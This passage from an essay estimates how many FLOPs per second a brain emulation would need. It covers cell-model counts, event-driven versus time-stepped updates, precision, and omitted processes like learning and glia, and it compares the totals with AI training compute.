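In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between a spiking network and the metabolome. This range spans seven orders of magnitude in compute, and the layer 5 cell model, at 10²⁰ to 10²¹, falls inside it. The participants were a selected group, since they had come to a workshop on brain emulation.

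The roadmap gives 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second for the spiking network, but as Carlsmith points out, its method of multiplying 10¹⁵ entities by 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 time steps a second gives 10¹⁹. The method also counts 10 FLOPs for every synapse at every time step. Counting them only when a spike arrives, with Carlsmith's ranges for firing rates and synapse counts, gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second.

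An older estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil has a similar weakness. In 2005 he gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which allows 1,000 calculations per spike at each synapse to cover interactions within dendrites. But he also assumed that each of 10¹⁴ synapses can act every 5 milliseconds. If each synapse instead receives one spike a second, the same generous allowance for dendrites gives 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

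Zanichelli and colleagues use the 2008 roadmap's definition of emulation and review progress since then. They say that a central question, which biological details a faithful emulation needs, is still unresolved. They list gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), specific proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is poorly understood. They propose answering the question in small animals first, by collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish larva or fly, building a model, and testing which details it needs. Until someone does this, the level of detail is a judgement call, and the FLOP/s total depends on it more than on anything else.

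### Most neurons are not layer 5 cells

Only 10 to 20 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum with about four short dendrites each. Multiplying the compute needed to simulate a layer 5 cell by 10¹¹ therefore treats every neuron in the brain as one of its largest.

A better count treats the two groups separately:

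- If all 20 billion cortical neurons take as many FLOPs as the layer 5 cell model (6.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s each), they take 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- If the other 66 billion are Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons with accurate steps of 0.01 milliseconds (1.2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s each), they take 8 × 10¹⁷.

The total is 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about a fifth of the 6.4 × 10²⁰ for 10¹¹ layer 5 cells. With 10 billion cortical neurons, it is about a tenth of the 10¹¹-cell total. The convolutional network's total falls in the same proportion, from 1.8 × 10²¹ to between 1.8 × 10²⁰ and 3.6 × 10²⁰. These smaller figures are still rough because some cortical cells have much smaller dendritic trees than a layer 5 cell, while human pyramidal cells may be larger than the rat cell the model copies.

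The correction matters much less for simple models. If every neuron needs the same compute, replacing 10¹¹ with 86 billion lowers the total by only 14 per cent. The synaptic budget doesn't change, because it starts from the number of synapses in the brain. Twenty billion cortical neurons with 10,000 synapses each would have 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is already within Carlsmith's range.

Simulations on supercomputers give a rough check. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time on the K computer, a machine with a peak of 1.13 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If the machine had run at its peak throughout, it would have used 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per simulated second, for about four-fifths as many neurons as the brain contains. The actual number must be much lower, because spiking simulations reach only a small part of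 a machine's peak. The neurons were simplified, so the run indicates how much compute this kind of model needs but doesn't test whether the model captures what the cerebellum does.

The compartment-count estimate agrees less well with the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex. According to *CerebroSim*, the run performed an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and took up to 32 seconds per simulated second. That makes up to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per simulated second, or 2.6 × 10⁷ per neuron per millisecond. The earlier compartment count for those cells gave 2.4 × 10⁵, about 100 times fewer. It implied that Fugaku reached 0.015 per cent of its benchmark speed, while the reported rate implies about 1.7 per cent.

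So either the count for those cells left out most of the arithmetic, for example by assuming too long a time step, or the program does a lot of unnecessary work. The count for the layer 5 cell could also have left out arithmetic. If it were 100 times too low as well, 20 billion cortical cells would take about 10²² FLOP/s instead of 10²⁰. So 10²⁰ is not a safe upper bound, though 10²² is still far below 10²⁴.

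### Time steps, events and precision

How often a program updates each part of the model can change the total compute as much as the choice of neuron model. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses counts computation only when a spike arrives. A program that updated all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes arriving at them.

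The same choice arises for the neurons. Sarpeshkar allows 1,200 FLOPs for a firing decision, as many as it takes to simulate one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, but appears to count them only when a neuron spikes. At one spike a second, this cuts the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 1.2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The reduction seems too large for a pyramidal cell, which may receive 10,000 spikes for each one it sends. Any of them could make it fire, so the program also needs some computation to determine that the cell stays silent.

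Shorter time steps increase the total. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study which found that, with simple integration methods, networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed steps on the order of 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. At 5 FLOPs per step, simulating 10¹¹ of these neurons would take 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, four times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure in the table.

Numerical precision doesn't change the number of FLOPs, but it changes how much hardware they need. Estimates of how finely the brain distinguishes values are low:

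- Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits for a variable such as a neuron's voltage.
- A 2015 study of synapse sizes found at least 4.7 bits per synapse.
- Some experiments suggest that a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, which is one bit.

Carlsmith bases his guess of 8 bits on these estimates. The standard benchmark for supercomputers uses 64-bit numbers, so comparing his totals with a supercomputer's rating understates what the machine could do on this work. Low precision suits matching better than simulating, because a detailed cell model adds a tiny change to each voltage and gate at every step, and 8 bits would round many of those changes away.

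### What the totals leave out

No row in the table includes learning. The simplest learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the spikes on either side of it, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Training by gradient descent, as in artificial networks, takes roughly twice the compute of running the same network without learning. More elaborate models give each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, which helps new memories form without erasing old ones. Carlsmith estimates, very loosely, that these synapses take 2 to 30 times as much compute as a synapse with one variable.

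He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, which gives the same 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range. Energy use weakly supports this. Lennie estimated that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

Structural changes are too rare to add much compute. In adult mice, about 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines disappear and form over two weeks. If 5 per cent of 10¹⁵ human synapses changed in that time, there would be about 4 × 10⁷ changes a second. Even at a million FLOPs each, they would add only 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

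Carlsmith gives several reasons his learning budget could be too low. If synapses must update their learning variables every millisecond, and not just when a spike arrives, each FLOP per update adds 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. There is no agreed model of how the brain learns, so learning is one of the largest gaps in the budget.

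Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, clearly affect what the brain does, but most of them spread slowly and act on many cells at once. A neuron needs several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a large signalling molecule, and cells that release the hormone oxytocin release a packet about once every few seconds. If all 10¹¹ neurons released a packet every three seconds, simulating each release with 10,000 FLOPs would add only about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still largely omit neuromodulation, and lack of data is probably a bigger reason than lack of compute.

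Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. Astrocytes, one type of glia, wrap around synapses and respond to their activity with changes in calcium. In zebrafish, astrocytes add up evidence that the animal's current actions aren't working and trigger a change in behaviour. Some astrocyte responses begin about 120 milliseconds after a neuron's activity, but many take seconds. Giving every glial cell as much compute as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would add about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though simulating such slow signals would probably take much less.

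By these estimates, the omitted processes might double or triple a total of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s but would add a negligible amount to one near 10²⁰. They matter more for how faithful a simulation is, since a simulated brain without neuromodulators could have plenty of FLOP/s and still behave incorrectly.

### Comparison with AI training

The compute used to train AI models is evidence about how much compute it takes to match the brain's abilities. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude language models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this includes the training that follows pretraining, but according to a reply to that post, the largest models may have used more. A brain running at the convolutional network's 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would perform about 2 × 10³⁰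 operations in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), which is 20,000 times 10²⁶. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would perform about 10²⁴, a hundredth of 10²⁶. Models trained with around 10²⁶ operations write code and solve science problems, so a system can learn at least those tasks with a tiny fraction of 2 × 10³⁰ operations. This makes it less plausible that matching a brain requires 10²¹ FLOP/s, but it doesn't settle the matter for skills the models lack. The models also learn from far more text than any person reads. Training compute isn't evidence about how much compute a simulation needs, because a language model doesn't reproduce the spikes of any neuron.
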